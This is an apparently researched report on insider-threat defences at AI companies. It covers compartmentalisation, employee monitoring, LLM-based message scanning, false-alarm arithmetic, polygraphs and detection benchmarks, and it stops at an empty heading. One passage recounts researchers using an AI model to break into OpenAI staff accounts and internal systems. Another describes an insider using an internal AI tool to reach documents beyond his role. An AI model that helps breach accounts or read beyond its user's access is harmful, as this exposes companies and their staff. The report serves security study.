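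OpenAI calls its compartments "tents". According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), which summarised a Financial Times report, the company restricted access to code, data and conversations about o1. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* adds that staff on the project, codenamed Strawberry, could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access. One person told the Financial Times that at first "you either had everything or nothing". Later the company gave more people access to the parts they needed without showing them the rest, which is closer to RAND's ISL3.

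Staff could read about many of OpenAI's other projects much more easily. In November 2026 Reuters reported, in a story carried by NDTV, that the company kept most of its code in a single repository. Five people familiar with its practices said that anyone with access to the code could see the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack. In 2023 a hacker took details about GPT-4 from Slack channels that, according to OpenAI, were open to the whole company.

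OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the monorepo contains neither all its code nor its model weights. The company and one of Reuters' sources said that it has since restricted access to sensitive work. One source said that in August the company moved a quarter of its production engineers to improving security infrastructure. The two accounts can both be true, because a shared repository without the most important details could still show a spy which projects exist, who works on them and which methods the company has adopted.

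The size and complexity of OpenAI's monorepo may once have protected it, because a human spy would have had to know where to look. AI agents can now search that much code quickly. In July, three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used one of Anthropic's models to break into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees, and from there reached some internal systems, including the monorepo. OpenAI thanked them and said it had reduced the risk of similar attacks. It has since recruited Cathedral Systems to test its defences and raised its top reward for reporting a flaw to $172,000, according to a company post reproduced in Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*.

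The same tools help people who already have a password. According to a court filing, Abdulrahman Alfozan also used OpenAI's internal AI tool to find documents that had little to do with his job, about executives visiting Saudi Arabia. Restricting access to the documents wouldn't have been enough if the tool could still read them and answer anyone's questions about them.

AI assistants therefore need the same limits as the person using them, and this matters more as companies use more of them. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026 interactive AI agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour worked by employees. Access rules alone cannot keep compartments separate once a model has been trained on documents from several of them, because its answers may mix them. "Feed it enough, it knows too much," one interviewee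 told Fortune (2026), adding that a model given too little cannot do its job. It is safer to train shared assistants on nothing secret and let them look up only the files the user is allowed to open.

Reporting on Google DeepMind has mostly covered what leaves the company. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had begun delaying some generative AI papers by six months. The delay slows competitors but doesn't limit what employees can read.

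### What divided knowledge costs

AI researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas. In the three-part recipe, a data team that knows nothing about the new architecture could spend months on a filtering method that improves the old architecture but harms the new one. Two teams in separate compartments might also run the same failed experiment, doubling the computing power used. At OpenAI, tenting reportedly made collaboration between teams harder and slowed development. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the rule against belonging to two compartments to be particularly difficult for AI research because researchers need to combine ideas across areas.

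Nobody has published a measurement of this slowdown inside an AI company. The nearest evidence comes from studies of secrecy between organisations. The economist Daniel Gross studied about 11,000 American patent applications that the government ordered inventors to keep secret during the Second World War. He found that the orders held back later inventions based on the secret ones and pushed the affected companies away from the fields the orders covered until at least 1960. The orders also seem to have kept the technology out of public view, as intended.

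In an experiment closer to daily research, published in 2015, Kevin Boudreau and Karim Lakhani set hundreds of programmers the same problem in computational biology and varied whether they could see each other's work in progress. Seeing it helped them improve existing solutions efficiently, but they tried a narrower range of approaches. Separate teams may therefore explore more widely, which helps early in a project, when nobody knows which idea will work. However, the programmers were competing strangers, and colleagues in one company have more reason to share their failures.

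Dividing knowledge can also keep people from recognising a threat. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, the CIA knew that two of the future hijackers were linked to al-Qaeda and that at least one had entered the United States, but it did not properly alert the FBI for well over a year. The 9/11 Commission urged agencies to replace "need to know" with a "need to share". Wider sharing reduced the risk of missed warnings but increased the risk of leaks. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst, copied about 250,000 diplomatic cables that the State Department had made more widely available after the attacks.

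An AI company faces a similar choice when a researcher in one compartment sees a model behave oddly and the person who could explain it is in another. Even Los Alamos, where General Leslie Groves wanted strict compartments, held a regular colloquium on the whole project. A company could give a small safety group access to every compartment, or let outsiders in. Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that Anthropic had opened its internal systems to METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Both solutions add people with broad access, whom a spy service would want to recruit.

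Some people think that dividing knowledge slows research too much, because speed protects a lead better than secrecy does. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", though he was describing their priorities more than defending them. A Pentagon advisory panel chaired by the physicist Frederick Seitz did defend this view in 1970. It warned that classified technical information might reach others within a year, and that secrecy stifled criticism and review at home. It also pointed out that America's lead in microwave electronics and computing had grown after the government released its wartime research in 1946.

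Whether the argument holds for AI depends on how a company's rivals make progress. Suppose that compartments slow the company's research by a tenth, which is only a guess. A rival that does its own research at full speed would then gain 1.2 months a year and close a four-month lead in a little over three years. A rival that depends on stolen ideas would gain nothing from the slowdown, because there would be less to steal. It trails by the time each idea takes to reach it, so compartments that lengthened this delay from two months to four would double the company's lead.

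Most serious competitors do some of both. This favours strict compartments for the few insights that a rival is unlikely to find soon on its own, and ordinary need-to-know rules for the rest. A company should also lift a compartment's restrictions once the idea appears in a published paper or a competitor's model, since the restrictions then slow down only its own staff.

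## Monitoring devices, messages and movements

Need-to-know rules limit what employees may open. A company that also wants to know what they do with their access has to monitor them.

A monitoring programme has four steps. The company collects records of what staff do, software scores the records for anything unusual, a person reviews what the software flags, and somebody decides what happens to the employee. Vendors sell software for the first two steps. The company has to handle the other two itself, and mistakes there do the most harm to innocent employees.

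Brass-Gershovich and colleagues at RAND propose monitoring individual staff from ISL3, with data loss prevention, behaviour analytics and random checks on people who handle algorithmic insights. At ISL4 they would add a surveillance programme that combines building-entry logs with information on trips to high-risk places, unusual meetings, and the content of staff communications and their metadata, such as who sent a message to whom and when. This is a large step up from ISL3, where monitoring mostly covers files.

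### What a company can collect

Much of the raw material exists before anyone starts a monitoring programme, because mail servers, code repositories and door readers keep logs anyway.

| Source | Metadata | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Files and code | Who opened, copied or uploaded which file, and when | The text or code itself |
| Email and chat | Sender, recipients, time and size | The message |
| AI assistants | Who used one, and which documents it looked up | Prompts and answers |
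| Calendars | Who met, where and for how long | Agendas, notes and recordings |
| Buildings | Badge swipes at each door | Camera footage |
| Travel | Destination and dates | Purpose and people met, if the employee reports them |

Metadata is easier to analyse than content and feels less intrusive, but it can reveal a lot. A record of weekly calls to a cancer clinic or a union organiser can suggest illness or union activity, even if nobody listens to the calls.

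It can also find a leaker quickly. In 2017 a news outlet showed US officials a copy of a secret National Security Agency report, and creases in the pages suggested that someone had printed it. The agency's logs showed that six people had printed the report. Investigators checked their work computers and found that one of them, the contractor Reality Winner, had exchanged emails with the outlet. She admitted the leak when the FBI questioned her. The emails were about a podcast, not the report, so an innocent colleague who had written to the outlet would have looked just as suspicious.

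Nearly all of these records come from the company's own systems. An employer normally can't see what is in a private email account or on a personal phone, unless the employee has installed company software on the phone to read work mail. RAND's researchers would ban personal devices from research work at ISL3. At ISL4 they would also forbid staff to share insights through any phone messaging app, including encrypted ones. A company can enforce that rule on phones it manages, but on other phones it has to trust employees to comply. Another ISL4 measure, which requires people to leave their phones outside certain rooms, is easier to enforce and doesn't involve inspecting the phones.

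Some employers also run services that people use privately. In 2012 Microsoft searched a blogger's Hotmail account to find out who had leaked Windows code to him, and identified an employee. When this became public in 2014, Microsoft promised to hand such cases to the police in future instead of reading customers' mail itself. AI companies face the same temptation, since their chatbots may be used by their employees, their employees' families and the journalists who write about them. They should make the same promise before they have a leak to investigate.

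### Blocking and tracing copies

Data loss prevention software runs on laptops, mail servers and the company's connection to the internet. It recognises protected material by a label on the file, by matching passages against known sensitive documents, or by looking for patterns such as passwords. It then records or blocks the transfer, or warns the user. At ISL3, companies would also ban USB drives and restrict printing, screenshots and copying text into other programs.

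Monitoring software can only protect what the company has identified as sensitive. John Carlin, a lawyer and former Justice Department official, advised AI developers to start by listing their proprietary data and who can access it, according to Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024). He found that some smaller companies hadn't thought about insiders at all.

Simple matching also fails when somebody disguises a file by changing its form, as Linwei Ding did with the files he took from Google. The operating-system tags that RAND adds at ISL4 deal with this because they follow every copy or extract. Researchers would then need a logged exemption for some ordinary work, such as moving a chart into a conference slide. If managers grant these exemptions automatically, the protection is weaker than it looks.

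Confidential text also leaves a company when staff paste it into chatbots for help. *Businesses can now see how employees actually use AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a product from the security company NordLayer that shows employers which AI tools their staff use. The product can also warn staff, remove sensitive details from a prompt or block it before it is sent. NordLayer, which sells the product and so has an interest in the claim, says that companies face dozens of chatbots they never approved.

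Watermarks and canary traps help to trace leaked material. A watermark might print the reader's name across each page, which also discourages sharing. A canary trap hides the mark in small differences between copies. Elon Musk has described catching a leaker at Tesla by sending everyone what looked like the same email, with either one or two spaces between sentences. Each gap can take two forms, so ten gaps are enough to give 1,024 people a unique copy.

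RAND's researchers suggest marking training recipes and parameter settings this way. That is riskier than changing the spacing in an email, because a colleague might rely on an altered number and waste an expensive training run. Varying the wording and leaving the numbers alone would be safer. The mark is also lost unless the leaker passes on the text itself. Even when it survives, it shows only whose copy leaked, and that copy may have been on a stolen laptop.

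Random spot checks cover things that software doesn't detect, such as papers left on a desk or a code name on a whiteboard. If a company checks 5 per cent of its staff each month, an employee has a 46 per cent chance of at least one check in a year. Spot checks mostly find carelessness, but they treat everybody alike because a manager's suspicions don't affect who is chosen.

Exit screening means searching people for drives, printouts and photographs as they leave a secure area. Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Axios that theft by insiders is hard to catch without constant cameras or a check at every exit. But searching bags does little if the same person can email a file from their desk. Screening makes most sense at ISL4, where the most sensitive computers have no connection to the internet, so a thief would have to carry something out.

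### Scoring behaviour against a baseline

Suppose an engineer opens an average of 40 research files a day, with a standard deviation (the usual size of the daily variation) of 10. The company sets its behaviour analytics software to raise an alert at three standard deviations above the average, which is 70 files. If the engineer opens 85 files one day, 4.5 standard deviations above the average, the software raises an alert.

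Now suppose the engineer opens 55 files every day. No single day comes near the threshold, but the week's total is 275, compared with a normal 200. Weekly totals have a standard deviation of only about 22, because busy and quiet days partly cancel out, so this week is about 3.4 standard deviations above normal. A programme would detect this only if it added up activity over longer periods.

Deciding what counts as normal behaviour is hard. Everybody opens more files before a product launch, so the software should compare people with their team as well as with their own past behaviour. New staff have no baseline, and if a thief was already copying files while the software was learning, the copying becomes part of the thief's baseline. Even with perfect data, a threshold of three standard deviations on a single measure would flag one or two people a day by chance in a company of 1,000, and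 a real programme would track dozens of measures.

ISL4 surveillance tries to do better by combining weak signals. For example, a researcher might fly to Singapore, come into the office on a Sunday, book a meeting with an unfamiliar team and then open that team's documents. Each action is ordinary, but together they might be worth checking. They would also fit somebody who had an idea at a conference and came in at the weekend to try it out.

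*Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Insider Threat* (Baweja, Barr and Murphy, 2025) reviews AI systems for detecting insider threats at nuclear sites, where insiders committed or assisted in virtually every theft whose circumstances are known. AI can watch many systems at once, day and night. But so few insiders are ever identified that developers have little data to train it on, and they must evaluate it with substitute measures that may not show how well it detects real insiders. An AI company would have even fewer cases to learn from.

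### Language models that read everything

Until recently, the cost of reading staff messages limited how many an employer could read. Suppose 3,000 employees each write 100 messages a day, averaging 50 words. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 1,000 hours to get through one day's messages, or a day's work for 125 people. RAND estimated in 2024 that a model like GPT-4 would cost half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, a language model could read the day's messages, about 20 million tokens, for about $100.

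Older monitoring software searched for keywords, so it could miss a message about a secret method that happened to contain none of them. A language model can judge whether a message describes the method, whatever words or language the writer used. It can just as easily identify which employees seem unhappy, are looking for other jobs or criticise the chief executive. When reading messages takes so little effort, only the company's own rules and the law prevent it from using the model for those purposes too.

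OpenAI reportedly uses a model to look for leakers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, which relayed a February 2026 report by The Information, the security team gives the model any news story about the company's internal affairs. The model, which can search internal documents and employees' Slack messages and emails, then lists the files or channels that contain the published information and who had access to them. The Information's report relied on one person familiar with the system, and nobody outside OpenAI seems to know whether the system has caught anyone.

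A list of people who had access to leaked information is a reasonable place to start but poor evidence of guilt. The list is nearly useless if the information was in a channel open to 2,000 people. Even for one of OpenAI's restricted "tents", a list of 12 names may put 11 innocent people under suspicion. It would also omit anyone who heard the information at lunch.

Conversations with AI assistants are a new kind of record. Microsoft keeps every prompt and answer from its Copilot assistant in a hidden mailbox folder that compliance staff can search (Illingworth, 2026, *Your Work AI Tool Is a Witness*). OpenAI's product for businesses keeps similar logs. In November Anthropic launched a tool that lets employers see their staff's chats with Claude (Wilkins, 2026, *Anthropic Debuts Tool for Your Boss to Spy on Your Claude Chats*).

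These logs can be useful to investigators. Abdulrahman Alfozan's questions to OpenAI's internal assistant about meeting rooms are part of the case against him. But people also ask chatbots about their health, job applications and managers, things they might never mention to a colleague. Illingworth wrote in September that no employer had yet been shown to have disciplined anyone for what they typed into a workplace AI tool.

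Companies also want AI to read staff messages so that AI agents can use the information, and this aim conflicts with security. Mint's *Why your boss wants to make sure AI can read your Slack* reported that executives are urging staff to post in channels open to the whole office. Wade Foster, the chief executive of the software company Zapier, had executives compete over who sent the largest share of their messages to public channels. He reached 79 per cent, and his marketing chief reached 98 per cent. If an AI company did this with research discussions, it would be easier for an insider to read about other teams' work.

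### Meta's record of staff activity

The fullest public account of detailed activity logging at an AI company concerns the Model Capability Initiative, which Meta announced in April 2026. The programme recorded how employees used their work laptops in order to train AI agents to use computers, not to catch spies. According to Mint's *What is mouse-tracking software that has fumed Meta employees in US*, the software captured mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional screenshots in selected programs, including Gmail, a code editor and Meta's own assistant. Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, told staff that they could not opt out on company laptops.

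Employees complained that the software also recorded code changes, web addresses they had copied, and when their computers slept and woke, according to HR Grapevine (2026). Meta replied that its models needed "real examples" of how people use computers and that it had safeguards for sensitive data. Entrepreneur's *Meta Moves Forward With Its Controversial Plan to Track Employees* reports that Meta presented the programme as an extension of existing practice, because its policies had long given it access to activity on company hardware. Meta promised to use the new data only for its models.

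In May, flyers in Meta's offices, including the bathrooms, asked staff whether they wanted to work at the "Employee Data Extraction Factory". Some employees delayed installing the software. In Britain, a group of Meta workers began a union drive, and the organiser's complaints included "authoritarian" monitoring, according to Politis' *Στα κάγκελα οι εργαζόμενοι της Meta*, which carried a Reuters report. In June, Meta let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and apply for an exemption.

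Later that month the company found that employees' recorded data was visible to everyone at Meta. An internal alert cited 45,000 database tables containing AI prompts, transcripts, private conversations and performance information, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta's Creepy Model Capability Program Unmasked*. Bosworth, who had promised that Meta would keep the data "tightly controlled", admitted that the rollout had not met the standards of the company's own privacy review. A spokesperson said Meta had no sign that any employee had improperly accessed the data. One employee wrote "I am incensed", according to Jacobs's *Meta hits pause on AI training project*.

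Meta suspended the programme. By September, more than 1,800 employees had signed a petition to scrap it, and Meta said participation would be optional if the programme returned, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026).

The anger is only a rough guide to how staff would react to security monitoring, because Meta was about to cut roughly 8,000 jobs and many employees feared they were training their replacements. The exposure matters more, because any monitoring programme creates a similar store of data. Keystrokes and screenshots from a researcher's laptop would also contain the methods the programme is supposed to protect. RAND's list of attack routes includes extra, less secure copies of sensitive data, and a badly guarded monitoring archive would be such a copy.

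### What happens after a flag

An analyst who receives an alert first looks for an ordinary explanation. An engineer who opened 85 files, for example, may have changed teams or been told to review old code. If the logs don't show the reason, the company can ask the manager or the engineer, restrict the engineer's access while it looks further, or call in lawyers and the FBI.

Analysts can be too quick to accept a computer's judgement. Baweja and colleagues cite a large body of evidence that people over-rely on AI systems, whose reasoning is often hard to explain. They say that a person must be able to explain any decision that affects someone's livelihood. "You copied 300 files from a project you left in May" is an explanation the employee can answer, unlike a risk score of 92.

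Questioning people early is fairer to innocent employees, but it also warns guilty ones. Ding booked his flight to Beijing after Google questioned him. OpenAI waited until its new conference-room camera recorded Alfozan, which was sensible because staff had already removed the device. When someone may still be copying files, it is better to suspend their access for a few days, on full pay, while an analyst checks the logs. A suspension will carry less stigma if the company does this routinely for unexplained alerts.

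It should also record why it cleared somebody. Otherwise three false alarms over three years might look to the next analyst like a pattern.

### Memory and private conversation

Workplace monitoring can't track what people remember. A researcher who learned a training method in March still knows it after resigning in June, and the company's logs will show only that they did their job. Monitoring also misses what people say at home, at parties or over dinner at a conference. The travel and meeting data collected at ISL4 might at best show that a contact took place, but not what anyone said.

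RAND's researchers conclude that technical controls alone cannot deal with these leaks. More intensive monitoring at work would not solve the problem, and a company that tried to monitor its staff's private lives would probably lose many of them. Compartmentalizing information helps more, and so do clear instructions, since many people would keep a secret if they were told exactly what to keep secret.

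### Narrowing the intrusion

A company can keep much of the security benefit of monitoring while reading far less of what its staff write. It could start by writing down which records it collects, what it may use them for and which subjects it will leave alone, such as medical matters, union activity and reports of safety concerns. RAND's measures include whistleblower protection at ISL2, so a company that followed them would have to protect its reporting channel before it began behaviour analytics. Staff should see the document before monitoring begins, and any new use of the records should need a new decision.

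Security teams can replace employees' names with pseudonyms in the alerts that analysts see. An analyst would see that "user 4172" had opened 85 files instead of the usual 40, and would ask for the name only if they found no explanation in the logs. This works poorly in a team of five, where an analyst could guess who the user was. Pseudonyms still discourage analysts from idly browsing employees' activity, and they hide names that might suggest an employee's ethnicity when an analyst first decides whether something looks suspicious.

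Reading the content of messages should require approval from two people, at least one of them outside the security team, and the approval should cover named accounts and dates. The same rule has to apply to AI, because later approval protects staff very little if a model has already read everyone's messages and reported which ones look disloyal. The company could let the model scan for passages from protected documents, and require approval before it searches for anything else.

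Limits on how long a company keeps messages protect staff from uses they didn't foresee when writing them. When Spirit Airlines closed in May 2026, it left about 100 million emails and 500 million Microsoft Teams messages, and Google offered $10 million for them. According to IBTimes UK's *Companies Are Selling Employees' Private Slack Messages and Emails to Train AI*, more than 120 members of Congress urged both companies to protect former employees' privacy, and Google said an independent third party would remove or disguise personal information. *Don't Forget, You Have No Privacy at Work* reports that SpaceX told staff in August that it would train its AI, Grok, on their data.

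Deleting all records quickly would hurt investigations, though. Google questioned Ding about a year and a half after his first upload, so a 90-day limit would have erased the early evidence. A reasonable compromise would be to keep records of file transfers for several years and the text of ordinary messages for a few months.

Investigators also need to be monitored, because they can see more than almost anyone else. In 2013 the National Security Agency's inspector general told Congress of 12 cases in the previous decade in which staff had deliberately misused surveillance, several times to spy on partners or former partners. In 2022 ByteDance, which then owned TikTok outright, admitted that employees hunting for leakers had obtained two journalists' TikTok data to check whether they had been near ByteDance staff. The company fired four people over the incident.

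RAND's ISL4 measures include storing security logs on media that nobody can overwrite. An AI company could store its own monitoring team's logs this way, make the team take the same compulsory holidays as other staff in powerful jobs, and have outside auditors sample its searches. It could also tell staff each year how many alerts the team had reviewed, how often it had opened messages, and how many of those cases turned out to be innocent.

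## How reliably screening and monitoring can find a rare spy

Vetting and monitoring both pick out staff who look suspicious. Nearly all of a company's staff are loyal, so most of the people flagged by even a fairly accurate method will be loyal. This is the main reason to doubt that a company can find spies by watching everybody.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

How far a company can trust a flag depends on the base rate of spies among its staff (*b*), the proportion of spies whom the method flags, or hit rate (*h*), and the proportion of innocent people whom it flags, or false-positive rate (*f*). The share of flagged people who are spies is then:

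(*b* × *h*) ÷ (*b* × *h* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, five of them spies, and uses a method that catches 80 per cent of spies and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. It flags four spies and about 50 innocent people, so only about 7 per cent of the people it flags are spies. A vendor would probably still advertise the method as 99 per cent accurate, because it classifies that share of the staff correctly.

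The figure of five spies is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. With one spy in the company, fewer than 2 per cent of the people flagged would be spies, and with 50 spies, 45 per cent would be. A company cannot work out from its own records how many spies it has or what share of them its method catches, because the records do not include the spies it missed. For half the people flagged to be spies when there are five, the method could flag only four innocent people in the whole company, a false-positive rate of 0.08 per cent.

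Monitoring software also scores people repeatedly. If it scores all 5,000 staff every week with a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, it will wrongly flag about five people a week, or 260 a year. If these errors fall at random, an innocent employee has a 5 per cent chance of at least one flag in a year and a 19 per cent chance over four years. But people with unusual jobs, such as those who work across several teams, would probably be wrongly flagged more often than others.

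Whether 260 false alarms a year is too many depends on what the company does with them. If an analyst spends two hours on each, the total is about 520 hours, roughly a third of one person's working year. A large AI company can easily staff that. But if each alarm leads to a suspension or an FBI interview, the company will seriously harm hundreds of loyal people to find a few spies.

Flags are much more reliable when investigators already have a short list, such as the six people who had printed the leaked National Security Agency report in 2017. One of the six was the leaker, and at that base rate the method in the example above would be right about 94 per cent of the time it flagged somebody. A method that performs badly when used to search the whole staff can therefore work well for investigating a known leak.

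### The polygraph

The polygraph records heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions, and the examiner judges from the charts whether the person is lying. US law bars most private employers, including most AI companies, from using it. But government agencies have used it for decades to screen staff for spying, and scientists have studied it more thoroughly than any newer method.

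The standard review is the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), which examined the Energy Department's testing of staff at its nuclear laboratories. The review based its estimates of accuracy on 57 studies. All concerned specific incidents, typically mock crimes, and only four also included the general questions agencies ask when screening employees. The review found a single field study of real screening, and that study had flaws.

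*The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (National Research Council, 2003) concluded that a polygraph test about a specific incident can tell lies from truth "at rates well above chance, though well below perfection", if the person has no training in beating it. It judged screening almost certainly less accurate. "Did you take the file home yesterday?" has a clear answer, but an honest employee asked during screening whether they have ever revealed classified information to an unauthorised person may not be sure.

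The reviewers imagined testing 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. They assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, meaning that a randomly chosen liar would look more deceptive than a randomly chosen truthful person 90 per cent of the time. They expected a real polygraph to do worse. An agency can set the test to catch most spies or to clear most loyal staff.

| | Set to catch most spies | Set to limit false alarms |
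|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail the test | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Share of failures who are spies | 0.5% | 5% |

Neither setting is much use for finding spies, and the reviewers concluded that the polygraph's accuracy was "insufficient to justify reliance on its use in employee security screening". They also cited evidence that truthful people from stigmatised groups, or whom others already suspect, may react in ways that look deceptive. In an AI company, this could turn suspicion of Chinese-born researchers into apparent evidence against them. A trained spy may know how to control these reactions. Aldrich Ames passed two polygraph tests while spying, and Ana Montes passed one.

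Reviews in 2004 and 2019 reached similar conclusions, according to *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers*, a Hindustan Times essay by a former CIA officer who has taken about a dozen polygraphs. In his experience, agencies don't treat the results as conclusive, but they can still reject an applicant because an examiner thought an answer was evasive. He thinks the polygraph is powerful mainly because it leads people to confess. Nervous applicants volunteer old drug use or undeclared relationships that an ordinary interview might not have uncovered.

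The Energy Department later cut the number of employees subject to the test from more than 20,000 to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. In October 2025, by contrast, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's office proposed random polygraphs for more than 5,000 people, according to Salon's *Pete Hegseth's polygraph theater* (2026). If examiners tested 5,000 people on the setting that catches most spies, about 800 loyal employees would fail.

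In summer 2026 the Pentagon polygraphed several dozen senior officials about leaks on weapons stockpiles. CBS News' *Top military officials faced polygraphs over leaks* quoted two sources as saying that nobody had failed the questions about leaking. This does little to clear them, because the sensitive setting should have failed about six of every 40 loyal people by mistake. The absence of failures suggests a strict setting, which fails so few people that most leakers would also pass.

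Investigators tested about 50 more people on the Joint Staff in August, according to Swan, Entous and Haberman's *Pentagon subjects 50 members of the joint staff to polygraph tests*. The polygraph is better suited to a leak investigation than to general screening, because the group is small and the questions are specific. But even if the leaker was one of the 50, a person who failed on the sensitive setting would have only about a 9 per cent chance of being the leaker.

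### Tests of detection software

Companies rarely share records of what their staff do, so most researchers test insider-threat software on invented data. They usually use the CERT dataset from Carnegie Mellon University, which simulates 1,000 employees over 17 months in 2010 and 2011. *User-Based Sequential Modeling with Transformer Encoders for Insider Threat Detection* (2025) reports that 70 of the 1,000 are malicious in one widely used release. That is 70 times the base rate in the example of 5,000 staff. If a detector had the same 80 per cent hit rate and 1 per cent false-positive rate, about 86 per cent of the people it flagged in this data would be malicious, compared with 7 per cent in the example.

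CERT's innocent employees are also too predictable. Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Facade* that CERT's designers generated their activity by random sampling. Real staff change projects and open unfamiliar files for good reasons, so a detector tuned on CERT will probably raise more false alarms in a real company.

Yu, Ma and colleagues (2025) made a harder test in *Chimera*, using language models to play the staff of three simulated 20-person organisations, some of whom stole data or sabotaged systems. Existing detectors had an average F1 score of 0.99 on CERT but 0.83 on the new data. F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of attacks caught, and 1 is perfect. All the detectors did much worse on data that differed from their training data. Even this test was easier than finding a rare spy, because about a fifth of the log entries came from attacks.

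Accuracy is even less informative about a detector than F1. *OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) reports that one detector reached 96.6 per cent accuracy on CERT. But software that never flagged anyone would be 99.9 per cent accurate in a company with five spies among 5,000 staff.

Flynt gave ten language models 51 days of simulated company records in which three employees misbehaved: one was careless, one disgruntled and one malicious. Some models reached perfect final verdicts, but models with equally good verdicts differed about a hundredfold in how many innocent events they flagged. In one scenario, an attacker tricked an employee over the phone and then used the employee's account. The weaker models detected the attack but misclassified the employee, so a company that acted on their verdicts could punish the victim.

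The most realistic published test comes from Google, which has used a detector called Facade since 2018. Facade learns which documents, databases and internal sites people in a given role normally use, and ranks staff by how far their recent activity departs from that pattern. Kantchelian and colleagues recruited 15 Google employees to look for sensitive information outside their own work for two weeks, using the access they already had. Some looked for AI research, including unpublished papers, source code and model weights.

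If analysts had checked the ten highest-ranked people each day, they would have found three or four of the 15 attackers, which is impressive in a company with more than 100,000 employees. But they would have made about 140 checks in two weeks, found an attacker in only one of every 40, and missed at least 11 attackers. The calculation assumes that analysts recognise every attacker they check.

Facade was better at picking out a few very unusual events. It could flag its highest-ranked attack event with a false-positive rate below 0.0003 per cent. However, Google records about 10 billion events a year after removing duplicates, so a rate of 0.0003 per cent would still produce about 30,000 false alarms a year, or about 80 a day. Facade therefore ranks people by a week of activity, so that investigators don't have to check every odd event.

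The volunteers searched outside their own work, which is the behaviour Facade can detect. Kantchelian and colleagues acknowledge that Facade cannot identify a rogue employee who opens sensitive files relevant to their job. The senior researchers who know most about how an AI company trains its models would be similarly hard to catch. Facade was already running when Linwei Ding used his authorised access to copy Google's files, but Google has not said publicly whether the system flagged him.

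These results support Baweja and colleagues' advice against using AI to predict who will become an insider threat. They would let AI inform a trained person, who then decides.

### Second checks and combined evidence

Supporters of monitoring can reply that a flag only has to show an analyst where to look next, not prove anything, much as a positive result in medical screening leads to a better test.

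Suppose analysts review the 54 people flagged in the example of 5,000 staff. They correctly identify 75 per cent of the spies and wrongly suspect 5 per cent of the innocent people. Three spies and two or three innocent people remain under suspicion, so about 55 per cent of the suspects are spies, up from 7 per cent before the review. However, the company now catches three of its five spies instead of four.

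This calculation assumes that the two checks are independent. Innocent people flagged by the software must be no more likely to fail the second check than other innocent people, and flagged spies no more likely than other spies. This is often untrue. A researcher who has just moved to a new project may open unfamiliar files, work late and message strangers, so two checks that both look at such behaviour will tend to make the same mistake. If the second check wrongly suspects 40 per cent of the flagged innocent people, 20 of them remain and only 13 per cent of the final suspects are spies.

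A second check should therefore use a different kind of evidence. If the software flags someone's file activity, the analyst could search personnel records for a recent transfer, or company registers for an undeclared business. These searches are quick, and most can clear an innocent person without making them answer an accusation.

Some evidence suggests that AI can help with the second look. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (2026) reports that customers at 208 organisations graded 1,088 alerts from Microsoft's system for investigating security incidents and judged 80.1 per cent correct. But the system looks for intrusions, which leave technical traces that a disloyal employee using their own password may not. It also starts from incidents that something else has already flagged, and real threats are much more common among those than spies are among a company's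 whole staff.

Combining different kinds of evidence can also cut false alarms at the start. On the CERT data, *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* (2026) reports that adding evidence from emails and sequences of behaviour reduced false positives from about 80 a day to six, which is still a lot for 1,000 simulated employees. Another version of the detector raised fewer than one false alarm every two days but caught almost nobody. The study treats CERT as data from a real company, so its figures are probably optimistic.

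Requiring several signals before investigating also means missing some insiders. In Flynt's test, a two-signal rule would always have missed the careless employee, whose only mistake was leaving a password in some code. Companies need a lower threshold for that kind of mistake, which they can usually fix with a friendly message.

The National Research Council found no test more accurate than the polygraph that agencies could use to check a failed result, and no serious research on combining the polygraph with other methods. It recommended that agencies treat a failed polygraph only as a reason to investigate further, never as grounds for action against an employee.

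### Deterrence

Monitoring could be worth having even if it caught nobody, provided it discouraged people from trying. The National Research Council thought the polygraph probably did deter some violations, although its evidence was indirect and included field reports. Deterrence depends on people believing the test works, whether or not it does. The council also warned that managers who believe in the test might relax other protections.

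Better evidence comes from a field experiment with 768 employees of an American telemarketing company, described in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators*. Callers earned bonuses for securing charity pledges, and managers rang some donors back to check. The researchers manipulated how many false pledges the company reported to each caller, so that monitoring seemed laxer than it was. A significant number of callers cheated more when they thought they could get away with it, but many others did not change their behaviour. Those who cheated more tended to be the ones who felt the company treated them badly.

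This suggests that visible monitoring would deter some opportunists, such as an engineer tempted to copy files before starting a new job. The evidence is weaker for spies. A caller who inflated a pledge risked a smaller bonus, whereas a coerced employee may fear the people threatening their family more than the company. A trained agent would probably avoid the monitored systems and rely on memory.

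Telling people they are being monitored can also undermine other reasons to behave well. Burbano and Chiles (2021), in *Mitigating Gig and Remote Worker Misconduct*, found that online workers broke the rules less when the employer told them about its values or gave them a code of ethics. The improvement largely disappeared when the employer also said it was monitoring them.

### How people respond to being watched

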